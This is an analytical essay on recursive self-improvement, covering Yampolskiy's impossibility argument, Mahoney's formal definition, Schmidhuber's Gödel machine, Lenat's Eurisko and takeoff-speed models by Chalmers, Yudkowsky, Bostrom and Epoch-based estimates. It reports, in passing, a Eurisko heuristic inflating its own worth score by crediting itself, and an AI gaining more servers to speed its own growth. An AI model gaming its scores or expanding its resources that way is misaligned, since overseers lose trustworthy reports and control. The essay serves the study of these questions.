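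It isn't always clear what it means for code to stay fixed. In a 2008 mailing-list thread called *A model of RSI*, Matt Mahoney, who had drafted a formal definition of recursive self-improvement, agreed with another participant that we can't distinguish a program's code from its data. The file sorter could consist of 100 lines of code that never change and carry out instructions from a file. If it rewrites the file, its behaviour can change completely.

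Yampolskiy also asks whether a recursive system could work in isolation, whether people could pause it, and whether it could guarantee never to become less intelligent, even temporarily. That guarantee might be impossible if every small change to the current design makes it worse. The file sorter, for example, might have to run slowly for a week while it moves its records to a better format.

### What existed in 2015

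Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that recursive self-improvement was "a purely theoretical concept with no working RSI software known to exist". Yet in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* he credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it. Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis used genetic programming, which evolves programs, to evolve better methods of genetic programming. According to Yampolskiy, a later self-modifying program by Schmidhuber could solve complex tasks. In 2001 Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter built a neural network that learned an excellent learning algorithm, though only for quadratic functions.

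These two statements are easier to reconcile if Yampolskiy is using a different standard in each. Programs that evolve better ways of evolving programs might meet the condition of getting better at getting better. But he doesn't report that any of them kept improving without diminishing returns or replaced its whole approach several times. He could fairly say that nothing worked if a program must meet all the conditions, but his own examples make that claim doubtful if it only has to get better at getting better.

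*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) reports that parts of the loop are now engineering practice, such as language models that train on data they generated or rewrite their own agent software. Conitzer writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that today's AI abilities make it seem plausible and companies are starting to pursue it. Neither claims that a system has met all five of Yampolskiy's conditions.

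### An attempted proof of impossibility

Yampolskiy also considers whether recursive self-improvement is possible at all. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a companion conference paper, contains a short argument that no program can do it intentionally:

1. Take a program, R<sub>1</sub>, that can't solve a certain problem.
2. Suppose it modifies its own code and can then solve the problem.
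3. The modification could be part of the process of solving the problem, so R<sub>1</sub> could solve it all along.
4. This contradicts step 1, so R<sub>1</sub> can't make any such modification.

Informally, he argues that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent".

The argument fails because "can't solve" has two meanings. One is that the program, as it is now, can't solve the problem within a given time. Suppose the file sorter has an hour to sort a million files. At 10,000 files a minute, it sorts only 600,000. That night it spends an hour rewriting itself and doubles its speed, and the next day it sorts 1.2 million files in an hour. It isn't a contradiction that the new program can do in an hour a job the old one couldn't. To finish the job by rewriting itself first, the old program would have needed two hours.

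"Can't solve" may instead mean that the program will never solve the problem, however long it runs and however it modifies itself. The conclusion then follows, but only because step 1 already rules out any modification that would help.

A weaker conclusion still holds. If a program has unlimited time and memory and gets no information from outside, its successors can't solve anything that it couldn't have solved by running them. But the proof doesn't rule out faster successors, and Yampolskiy's own definition of improvement includes greater speed. Suppose R<sub>1</sub> would need 1,000 years to solve a problem, but spends one year producing a successor that solves it in a day. The modification has saved almost 999 years, even though R<sub>1</sub> could have solved the problem without it.

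The argument would also prove too much. None of its steps uses the word "intentional", so it would rule out accidental improvement as well. Applied to a student who can't solve quadratic equations, it would imply that she can't learn to solve them by herself, because if she could learn, she could already solve them.

Yudkowsky had rejected similar reasoning seven years earlier in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), comparing it to arguing that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. Even if a later system is in some sense implicit in an earlier one, he wrote, it can do more in a given period of time. Hall used a similar image in arguing that a mind made of software might improve itself without limit. A small animal eating in nibbles could eventually eat the same food that a large one eats in gulps, but it would starve if it needed a large animal's dinner every day.

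Yampolskiy also cites a more technical argument, that no computer program can output another of greater algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system can't increase its complexity in this sense, but denies that this prevents it from becoming more capable. He imagines a short program that simulates the evolution of 10<sup>44</sup> organisms and prints the winner. The winner might be extremely sophisticated, but its algorithmic complexity is no greater than the program's, because running the program produces it. Adding random errors to the winner would increase its complexity and probably make it worse.

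Yampolskiy presents his proof only as an attempt, and concludes that the debate will continue until somebody finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a working system. Some of the other obstacles he lists are harder to dismiss. Harmless bugs are difficult to detect and could build up over many generations until they caused a breakdown. A system complex enough to improve itself might also be unable to understand something that complex, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. As a system grew, it might need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so even one that understood itself completely at first could lose that ability. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. But a system may not need to understand all of itself at once. To rewrite its search routine, the file sorter had to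 understand only that routine and how to test a replacement.

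## What does it mean for the improver itself to improve?

On Thursday night the file sorter's new search routine raised the sorter's speed from 12,000 to 13,800 files a minute. The old routine, given the same starting program and the same hour, would have reached only 12,600, so the extra 1,200 files a minute must come from the new routine. This comparison distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary self-improvement.

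The new routine has a higher improvement capacity, which is how good a successor an improver can produce from a given starting system with a given budget. Let C(I, S, B) be the performance of the successor that improver I produces from system S with budget B. A later improver I<sub>2</sub> is better than an earlier one, I<sub>1</sub>, if

C(I<sub>2</sub>, S, B) > C(I<sub>1</sub>, S, B).

Chalmers' G′ is a similar measure without a budget, since it covers anything a designer could create in any amount of time. Most searches involve some luck, so C has to be an average over many attempts.

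The starting system has to be the same because easy improvements run out. In the earlier example of a sorter that could never pass 20,000 files a minute, the sixth night's routine gained 907 files a minute, slightly less than the first night's. If it had started from 10,000 files a minute, as the first night's did, it would have gained 6,000.

Which of two improvers is better can also depend on the starting system. A routine that makes small adjustments may do well with a badly tuned program but find nothing to change in a well-tuned one. The comparison can depend on the budget too. The sorter's new routine uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next, so with time for only three trials it might do no better than guessing. Anyone who claims that an improver has improved therefore needs to specify the starting systems and budgets.

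### A compiler that optimizes itself

In ordinary improvement, as Yampolskiy reports Yudkowsky's distinction, one component optimizes another. Recursion requires more than the two being the same program. A compiler that optimizes its own source code is both the optimizer and the thing optimized, but it doesn't become a better improver.

Yampolskiy suggests that such a compiler might become 20% more efficient the first time, 3% more the second time, and soon stop improving. Suppose the original compiler takes 60 minutes to optimize the file sorter, and the optimized sorter runs 10% faster. If the third round brings no gain, the results are as follows.

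| Compiler | Speed (original = 100) | Time to optimize the file sorter | Gain in the file sorter's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 60 minutes | 10% |
| After one round | 120 | 50 minutes | 10% |
| After two rounds | 123.6 | 48.5 minutes | 10% |
| After three rounds | 123.6 | 48.5 minutes | 10% |

The last column never changes, because an optimizing compiler must preserve what a program does. A compiler turns one program into another, so when it optimizes itself, the new version compiles the file sorter faster but must produce exactly the same code as before.

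Yampolskiy treats this as a process that converges to a fixed point, but it would be disqualified even if its gains never shrank. If the compiler became 20% faster in every round forever, the file sorter would still gain only 10%. Conversely, Wang's four-program system became better at finding the best program before it reached that program and stopped changing.

To become a better improver, the compiler would have to change what it does, for example by adding an optimization technique that makes the file sorter 15% faster. The new compiler's output would then differ from the old one's, so the change could no longer be verified by checking that the two match. Verifying it would require a test of whether the new output is better.

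An optimizer and the program it optimizes can be different programs. If program A rewrites program B and B then rewrites A, neither changes itself, but both may become better improvers.

### Faster searches and better searches

Given 55 minutes, the original compiler wouldn't finish the file sorter, but the faster version after one round would. Given an hour or more, both produce the same result. A faster improver therefore has more improvement capacity only where time limits what it can find.

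Speed usually helps a search routine more, because the routine can use the time it saves to try more changes. Suppose the file sorter's old routine tries 200 changes an hour, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a major improvement. One new routine works the same way but twice as fast. Another is no faster, but chooses its changes so well that each has a 1 in 100 chance.

| Routine | Trials in an hour | Chance of success in an hour | Chance of success in 200 trials |
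|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 18% | 18% |
| Twice as fast | 400 | 33% | 18% |
| Better choices | 200 | 87% | 87% |

Given an hour on the same computer, both new routines have more improvement capacity than the old one, but given a budget of 200 trials, only the routine that makes better choices does. Computer time is the natural budget when trials use little else, but the number of trials may matter more if each one uses up something scarce, such as an expert's attention.

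A faster processor doesn't count in either case, because it gives the later routine more computation than the earlier one had. A new algorithm that only speeds up the search does count by the criterion of improvement capacity if the time saved leads to a better successor.

Making the improving routine faster helps only up to a point, but making it better at choosing what to try may not have that limit. If the sorter had only 150 possible settings, the old routine could try them all within its hour, and a faster one would find the same best setting. A routine that chooses better might look beyond the settings and try a different sorting method.

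An improver can also get better at judging changes. Suppose one setting is 2% faster than another, but sorting times vary by 5% between batches of files. A routine that times each setting on a different batch will often keep the slower one. If it times both on the same batches, it will keep the faster one more often, even though the candidates are the same.

### Mahoney's definition

In June 2008, Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked the SL4 mailing list for a model in which agents improve their own intelligence or some similar measure. He excluded genetic algorithms, because their agents change at random and an outside formula selects among them. He also excluded agents that receive outside information on how to improve. Three months later he circulated a formal definition of his own, which Yampolskiy summarizes. It has four parts:

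1. A goal, G, is a function that gives every natural number a score. P(t) is the number that program P outputs when it gets the input t and runs for t steps, or 0 if it hasn't finished by then.
2. P has the goal G if, after some point, the score G(P(t)) goes on rising as t increases and has no maximum.
3. Program Q improves on P if both have the goal G and, roughly, Q gets ahead of P and doesn't lose its lead for good. An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs in which each improves on the one before.
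4. P<sub>1</sub> is recursively self-improving if it begins an improving sequence in which each program outputs the next when it gets the special input −1.

A program that only raises a counter can satisfy all of this. Suppose a number's score is the number itself, so bigger is better. Program P<sub>n</sub> stores the number n. When it gets an ordinary input t, it outputs t + n. When it gets −1, it outputs a copy of itself that stores n + 1.

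With the input 1,000, and assuming 1,000 steps are enough to finish, P<sub>1</sub> outputs 1,001, P<sub>2</sub> outputs 1,002 and P<sub>50</sub> outputs 1,050. Each program's output keeps growing as t increases, so each has the goal. Once a program and its predecessor both have time to finish, the program's output is always exactly one higher than its predecessor's. The sequence never ends, so P<sub>1</sub> is recursively self-improving by Mahoney's definition.

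But the improver has not improved, because the part of the program that makes its successor is the same in P<sub>50</sub> as in P<sub>1</sub>. If we give both a program that stores 100, each will produce one that stores 101. The definition therefore captures endless repeated improvement, which is different from getting better at improving.

A small change to the counter program would make it satisfy the criterion of improvement capacity. Suppose each program also stores a step size, adds it to the counter, and gives its successor a step size one larger. Given a program whose counter is at 100, the first improver would produce one at 101, and the tenth would produce one at 110. This is recursive self-improvement, but the measure is worthless. We can use the criterion to test whether an improver has got better at raising a score, but we still have to choose a score worth raising.

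Mahoney had described his own example program as "rather trivial", and two days after circulating the definition, he agreed that it didn't distinguish recursive self-improvement from a simple program with a goal. He then listed cases he might count as recursive self-improvement, including books on how to write books and the use of computers to design faster computers. He would not count machine learning, human education, evolution or economic development.

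He suggested that a recursively self-improving system differs in using no information that it lacked at the start. Its agents must know the goal and be able to test their own progress towards it. This doesn't exclude the counter, which needs no outside information and can check that one number is larger than another. It might exclude the file sorter, which learns which settings work by timing them on real files.

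### Why the nth program contains so little new information

Mahoney also proved that, in his model, the algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest description) of the nth program in such a sequence grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

The proof depends on the fact that each program completely determines the next. To describe P<sub>n</sub>, it is enough to give P<sub>1</sub> and the instruction "ask for the successor n − 1 times". The instruction has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> n binary digits. If K stands for complexity, then

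K(P<sub>n</sub>) ≤ K(P<sub>1</sub>) + log<sub>2</sub> n + a small amount,

where the small amount covers the fixed part of the instruction and a few digits to mark where n ends. After a million generations, the program may be enormously long, but it can contain only about 20 more bits of information than the first one. That is less than three characters of ordinary text.

The stronger claim that Yampolskiy cites, that no program can output a more complex one, is false. Peter de Blanc refuted it on the same mailing list with a machine, much like the counter, that copies itself and raises a model number each time. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some descendant must be more complex than the first. The parent of the earliest such descendant is no more complex than the first machine, so it has output a machine more complex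 than itself.

Yampolskiy takes Mahoney's bound to mean that, in practice, recursive self-improvement could add very little knowledge. But the bound is on complexity, which doesn't measure ability. Tom McCabe, replying to de Blanc, wrote that a billion personal computers probably have roughly the same complexity as one, yet are far more useful. He added that the bound hardly applies to any real device, because real devices receive a huge amount of complex input.

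*contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a discussion on LessWrong, agrees that a program can model the world better without a more complex description, but accepts that a predictor needs high complexity to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. The bound therefore limits a closed system that must predict all such sequences, but it implies little about a system that reads files or runs experiments. It also applies equally to the plain counter and the counter with a growing step, so we can't use it to tell whether an improver has improved.

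### The Gödel machine

Mahoney's programs have to produce successors, but they don't have to change how they do it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a design that can change every part of its software, including the part that looks for changes. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system could make statements about itself.

The initial software combines an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, with a proof searcher, which tries out programs that write mathematical proofs. It also includes axioms that describe the computer, the software itself, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

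The proof searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of keeping the current software and searching on.

The machine makes the rewrite when it finds such a proof. The right-hand side includes everything the current software might find later, so a rewrite must also beat waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the utility function and the axioms, provided the axioms are consistent.

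The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and take a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to carry out. Schmidhuber notes that it may be easy to prove the rewrite worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring. If the new searcher then finds better rewrites in the same time, the machine's improvement capacity has risen.

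The design permits this but doesn't guarantee it, because the machine accepts any change that it can prove will raise its utility. It might change only the problem solver and leave the proof searcher alone, which would be ordinary self-improvement. In some environments it might even become a worse improver. Schmidhuber writes that if the machine gets its reward by repeating one simple action forever, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to act faster. That would raise its utility but leave it unable to improve itself again.

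The machine may also find nothing to change. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. With limited time and memory, it also misses improvements whose proofs are too long. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much in such cases either. But people often adopt a change without proof because it worked in tests, as the file sorter does every night.

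Yampolskiy mentions two further obstacles for systems that reason about their own changes. By Löb's theorem, a consistent mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true, which makes it harder for a machine to verify a successor that relies on the same kind of proofs. The second obstacle is the "procrastination paradox", in which a system can put off a change forever because making it a day later would always be just as good. Schmidhuber offers an alternative rule that accepts any rewrite at least as good as carrying on without it, which would break such a tie. But under this rule the machine could also modify itself without improving.

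Schmidhuber's earlier, practical systems relied on measurement instead of proof. Their learning programs could alter how they altered themselves. At certain times, the success-story algorithm checked each change and undid it if reward had not come in faster since then. Because the check covered everything after a change, it could keep one that helped only by making later changes better. Suppose the file sorter's new search routine brings no gain on Wednesday but large gains over the following month. A check on Thursday morning might undo it, whereas a check a month later would keep it. But the later check could also keep a useless change if the files happened to become easier to sort that month.

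### Eurisko

Much earlier, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had tried to build a program that improved its own methods of discovery. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which explored mathematics by making small changes to pieces of code that represented mathematical concepts. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which changes to try and to judge which results were interesting. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was apparently limited because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. AM therefore added to its stock of concepts without improving the heuristics it used to find them.

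Lenat began the Eurisko project in 1976 to treat heuristics as one more field for the program to explore, which turned out to be much harder than he expected. In *EURISKO*, he concluded that AM had worked because its programming language, LISP, was closely related to mathematics. A small change to a useful piece of LISP code often produced another useful concept. But when Eurisko changed heuristics written in LISP in the same way, the new rules were almost always useless or worse.

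Lenat therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of entries, such as its conditions, its actions and its estimated worth. Small changes to these entries usually produced rules that at least made sense. This was a large gain in improvement capacity, since the same kinds of changes now led to better results, but the gain came from Lenat himself.

Eurisko worked in eight areas, from number theory to computer chip design, and one of them was discovering heuristics that help to discover heuristics. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of warships. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how Eurisko designed ships, simulated a battle, analyzed the result, adjusted the fleet and tried again. Designing better fleets is ordinary improvement, which becomes recursive if the program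 also finds better rules for designing them.

Lenat wanted Eurisko to change its control code as well, which selected the task to work on and the heuristics to apply. He stored a description of this code among the concepts the program could edit. This helped Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop. But when it modified the control code, it always introduced bugs, which Lenat attributed partly to its poor mastery of programming. Full access to its own code was not enough for Eurisko to improve it, and Hanson and Yudkowsky later agreed that the same is true of AI in general.

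Judging the new heuristics was also a problem. One of the first that Eurisko created soon had a worth score of 999, almost the maximum. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture. To prevent this, Lenat stopped the heuristics from modifying some of the code, which protected the scores but also meant that Eurisko couldn't improve that code.

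Lenat did much of the judging himself. After each run of about 12 hours, he removed the heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the Traveller victory and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. If the rules improved from one week to the next, the improver was Lenat and Eurisko together. In Yampolskiy's terms, this would be indirect recursive self-improvement at most.

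Haase partly rebuilt both AM and Eurisko, and in *Discovery Systems* (1987) he gave another reason why such programs stall. He argued that a discovery program must be able to use its new concepts to make further discoveries. For example, a program that combines concepts two at a time and starts with 100 of them has 10,000 ordered pairs to try, including each concept paired with itself. If it can't use the results in new combinations, it will eventually run out of pairs.

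His example of this failure comes from AM. One of its heuristics turned any two lists of the same length into identical lists by replacing every item with the letter T. A list of three items became T, T, T, which Lenat recognized as the number three, and AM went on to explore arithmetic. But the heuristic could recognize only a few simple differences between lists and could do nothing further with its own rows of Ts, and AM used it only once.

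LessWrong calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems because its heuristics could modify themselves. But this doesn't show that its later heuristics were better at finding heuristics than the original ones. To find out, we would have to give both sets the same starting knowledge and computer time, with nobody removing bad rules by hand. Outsiders had little chance to try this for four decades, because the code became public only after the death of Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, in 2023.

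### Who improves the improver of the improver?

One objection to using improvement capacity as the criterion is that it seems to require either an endless series of improvers or a top level that never changes. On Wednesday, part of the file sorter rewrote the search routine but did not itself change. If recursion means that the improver improves, then that part should improve too, and so should whatever improves it. Good's definition of learning led to the same kind of series.

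One reply is that a single editable level can replace the whole tower. If the file sorter's rewriting program can take any program as its input, it can rewrite the sorting code, the search routine or its own source code, and each new version can do the same. Nobody then has to build a separate third or fourth improver. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used this arrangement in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* when they ran a "seed improver" on itself.

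Schmidhuber gives the same reply for the Gödel machine, and he describes its "meta-levels" as collapsed into one. Before the machine accepts a rewrite, it has to prove that the rewrite is useful over the rest of its lifetime, including its effect on all later rewrites. The same test applies to a change to the proof searcher that would help today but lead to worse changes next year.

This removes the need for an endless series of improvers, but each change still has to meet some standard. The Gödel machine can replace its utility function only with one that is better according to the current function, so every later function depends on the first. If the designers made a mistake in the first one, the machine might never have a reason to correct it.

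Even if the top level never changes, the levels below it can become better improvers, as Baum argued in his exchange with Yudkowsky. The file sorter could follow one fixed rule, to keep whichever search routine finds the largest gain in an hour, and its search routines could still get better for years. The criterion compares what an earlier and a later improver can produce, so it doesn't require everything in the system to change.

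It matters what the improvers are working on. Wednesday's routine is better than the old one at finding settings for the sorter, but it can't write search routines, and the part of the program that writes them hasn't improved. The next time the file sorter tries to replace its search routine, it will be trying to improve on Wednesday's version with the same rewriting skill that produced it.

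## When does recursive improvement become explosive?

An improver can keep getting better while its gains shrink, as the file sorter's did when it neared the disk's maximum speed. Calling the process explosive takes a further condition, and authors have used at least four:

- Progress is faster than in any past science. Good defined "explosive" this way in his 1962 note.
- Every generation gains at least a fixed ratio, such as 10%. Chalmers' argument for superintelligence relies on this.
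- The growth rate itself rises, for example from 10% a year to 20% and then 40%. Thorstad includes this in the hypothesis he criticizes.
- The growing quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Ray Solomonoff's model of 1985, described below, has this result.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call it a "self-sustaining acceleration" if AI systems can make progress accelerate without any increase in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Good's definition does not require this. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "singularity" and remarks that few, if any, authors find the one about infinite progress plausible.

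### One equation, three outcomes

A single equation can show how these conditions differ. Let I be the ability of a system that improves itself, on a scale where it starts at 1, and suppose that

dI/dt = c × I<sup>p</sup>.

The left-hand side is how much I rises in a year. The constant c sets the initial pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly the system's ability affects its own progress. If c is 0.1 a year, the system initially improves at 10% a year, whatever the value of p.

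| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With p at 0.5, the growth rate falls from 10% a year to 5% by year 20. With p at 1, it stays at 10%, which is ordinary exponential growth. With p at 1.5, it reaches 20% in year 10 and 40% in year 15, and I grows without bound as year 20 approaches. The three systems are hard to tell apart for the first five years.

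The system gets better at improving itself in all three cases. By the time I reaches 4, its yearly gain has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 with the lowest exponent, to 0.4 with the middle one and to 0.8 with the highest. Recursive self-improvement therefore doesn't imply an explosion in the sense of a rising growth rate.

The exponent p combines the improver's ability with the difficulty of its task. Suppose a level 4 improver works four times as fast as a level 1 improver on the same starting system, but a level 4 system is twice as hard to improve as a level 1 system. The annual gain then only doubles between levels 1 and 4, which corresponds to p = 0.5. Because I quadruples while the gain doubles, the growth rate halves despite the improver's greater ability. If the level 4 system were instead four times as hard to improve, p would be 0, and I would rise by 0.1 a year forever even though the improver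 kept getting better.

Even the slowest system in the table can satisfy Chalmers' condition, which allows each generation to take longer than the last. If each doubling counts as a generation, the first three take about 8, 12 and 17 years.

Whether progress is faster than in any past science depends on c as well as p. If c were 10 a year and p were 0.5, I would grow 36-fold in the first year, though its percentage growth rate would fall throughout. If c were 0.0001 a year and p were 1.5, I would rise by only about 11% in the first thousand years but would become infinite after 20,000 years.

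If p is constant and above 1, the growth rate rises and growth becomes infinite at a finite date. If p varies, the growth rate can keep rising without this happening. For example, a system that grew by 10% in its first year, 11% in its second, 12% in its third and so on would always be accelerating but would remain finite at every date.

Changing the scale also affects the two conditions differently. A logarithmic scale turns constant percentage gains into shrinking ones, as it did for Chalmers' machines. But the curve that becomes infinite at year 20 still does so on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Only a scale with a maximum score, like the 0-to-1 scale Hutter discussed, would remove the infinity.

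Sandberg uses the same equation for the growth of knowledge, and reports an economic argument that only p = 1 is plausible, because knowledge would become infinite at some future date if p were higher and would have been zero at some past date if p were lower. For the slowest system in the table, that past date would be 20 years before the start. Sandberg replies that a simple model doesn't have to hold for all time, since it can describe growth well for a while and then fail when something outside the model becomes important.

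In the economist Michael Kremer's model of human population, for example, more people produce more inventions, and better technology feeds more people. Population then follows the equation with p = 2, so doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. According to Sandberg's review, actual population growth departed from this kind of curve in the 1970s, so growth can evidently accelerate for a long time without reaching infinity.

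### Faster machines and better machines

In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers later called a speed explosion. Suppose a community of machine researchers takes four years to double its speed. If each doubling requires the same amount of work, the next takes two years, the one after that takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within eight years, and Solomonoff called the end of that period the "infinity point".

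A speed explosion only requires machines to think faster, so Chalmers combined it with his argument about intelligence. He imagined that each machine takes two years, as it experiences time, to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two years by our calendar, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 4, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years.

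The tenth generation would take about 34 hours to build. It would be 1,024 times as fast as the original machine but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Without the gains in speed, every generation would take two years, and the 49 generations that Chalmers' example of superintelligence requires would take 98 years. Intelligence grows without limit because each generation is more intelligent than the last by a fixed ratio, and the shrinking generation time makes this happen by a finite date.

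Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would stop the process before it reached infinity. A much more ordinary obstacle, such as factory work that faster thinking can't shorten, would also remove the finite date. If each generation needed three months of this work, ten generations would take about six and a half years instead of four, and every later one would take slightly more than three months. Speed would still double about four times a year, but the growth rate would level off.

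### Chain reactions

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses nuclear fission to explain what an intelligence explosion would require. He describes the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

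In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,156 generations, or two minutes. Fermi stopped the reaction after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, when the number had risen more than 16,000-fold.

The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. For the prompt neutrons alone, which appear immediately, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k for these neutrons had been 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per generation would have been the same, but growth would have been 1,200 times as fast.

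The growth rate stays constant as long as k does, even in a bomb, where Yudkowsky puts k at about 2.3. A nuclear chain reaction can therefore be explosive without a rising growth rate, because its generations are extremely short and each is much larger than the last.

Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't arguing by analogy. Uranium atoms are not intelligent, and a pile of bricks won't try to push out a rod that absorbs its neutrons, but an AI might look for a way around an obstacle. He used k for what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more cognitive work a system can do after it puts cognitive work into getting bigger or faster computers or better algorithms.

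He set out three positions on this question. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, perhaps because each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computation. An AI that invests w units of work then gets back only the logarithm of w. Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units return 6.908. If the AI adds this to its original investment, the return rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

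In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, roughly as it has been for the world economy. Any single AI contributes little compared with billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually as machines do more of the work. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year.

In an "intelligence explosion", k for prompt returns is well above 1. Prompt returns come from changes a system can make without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, such as rewriting its software or getting access to more servers. As evidence, Yudkowsky argued that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

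The comparison adds a distinction between quick and slow feedback that Chalmers' proportionality thesis leaves out. Two AI systems could produce equally good successors, yet their growth could differ as much as that of the two uranium piles if one edits code and the other designs chips. However, Yudkowsky had no value of k for any AI system and no unit for measuring cognitive work. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate between which two layers of bricks his pile would become critical, but Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to do the same. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and specify which historical observations would refute it.

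### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the problem into effort and difficulty:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, so p is 1. With the same rise in optimization power, p is below 1 if recalcitrance also rises and above 1 if it falls. For example, recalcitrance might fall for a while when a machine first learns to read well, because it could then absorb what people have already written.

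Bostrom's optimization power includes work by people, which the equation with a single I leaves out. As an invented example, suppose people contribute 90 units of effort and the AI contributes 10. If the AI doubles its contribution, the total rises from 100 to 110, so progress speeds up by only 10%. If the AI instead starts at 900 units, doubling its contribution raises the total from 990 to 1,890, or by 91%. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Before that point, the feedback may hardly affect the pace of progress, even if it later becomes strong enough to cause an explosion.

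He classifies takeoffs by elapsed time. A transition from human level to superintelligence is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. A fast takeoff could happen at a constant growth rate if the rate was high enough.

The ratio separates two quantities that anyone arguing about intelligence explosions has to estimate, but it provides no units for either. It also risks being circular. If a team works hard and its AI barely improves, we could say that recalcitrance was high, but that only restates the result. To predict anything with the ratio, we would need to measure recalcitrance before the improvement happens.

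### Returns to software research

Economists have tried to estimate the exponent from data. One attempt is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Eth and Davidson ask whether software progress would accelerate by itself, without additional hardware, if AI systems could do every task in AI research. They measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Software doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much cognitive work.

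Recursive improvement becomes explosive when r is above 1. Each doubling of software then takes less than twice as much research as the last, so the doublings speed up. The commenter made this point in answer to Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days with r at 3, or 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with r at 0.7. In the second case, progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

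This measure corresponds closely to the exponent p. Let Q be all the research done so far, and suppose that software I equals Q<sup>r</sup> and that machines add to Q at a rate proportional to I. Then p = 2 − 1/r. Growth is exponential when r = 1, follows the curve that becomes infinite at year 20 when r = 2, and follows the slowest curve in the table when r = 2/3.

The best estimate that Eth and Davidson report comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. For image-recognition software, Epoch compared improvements in training efficiency with the number of researchers in the field and got an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve problems in logic. Eth and Davidson consider these other estimates less relevant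 to advanced AI. After allowing for new capabilities and for improvements made after training, they put r at roughly 1 to 4.

They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. At the lower end p is 0, so software improves by the same amount every year, and at the upper end p is 1.5. They think there is a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would accelerate in this way if nobody added hardware or deliberately prevented the acceleration.

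### Whether feedback is strong enough now

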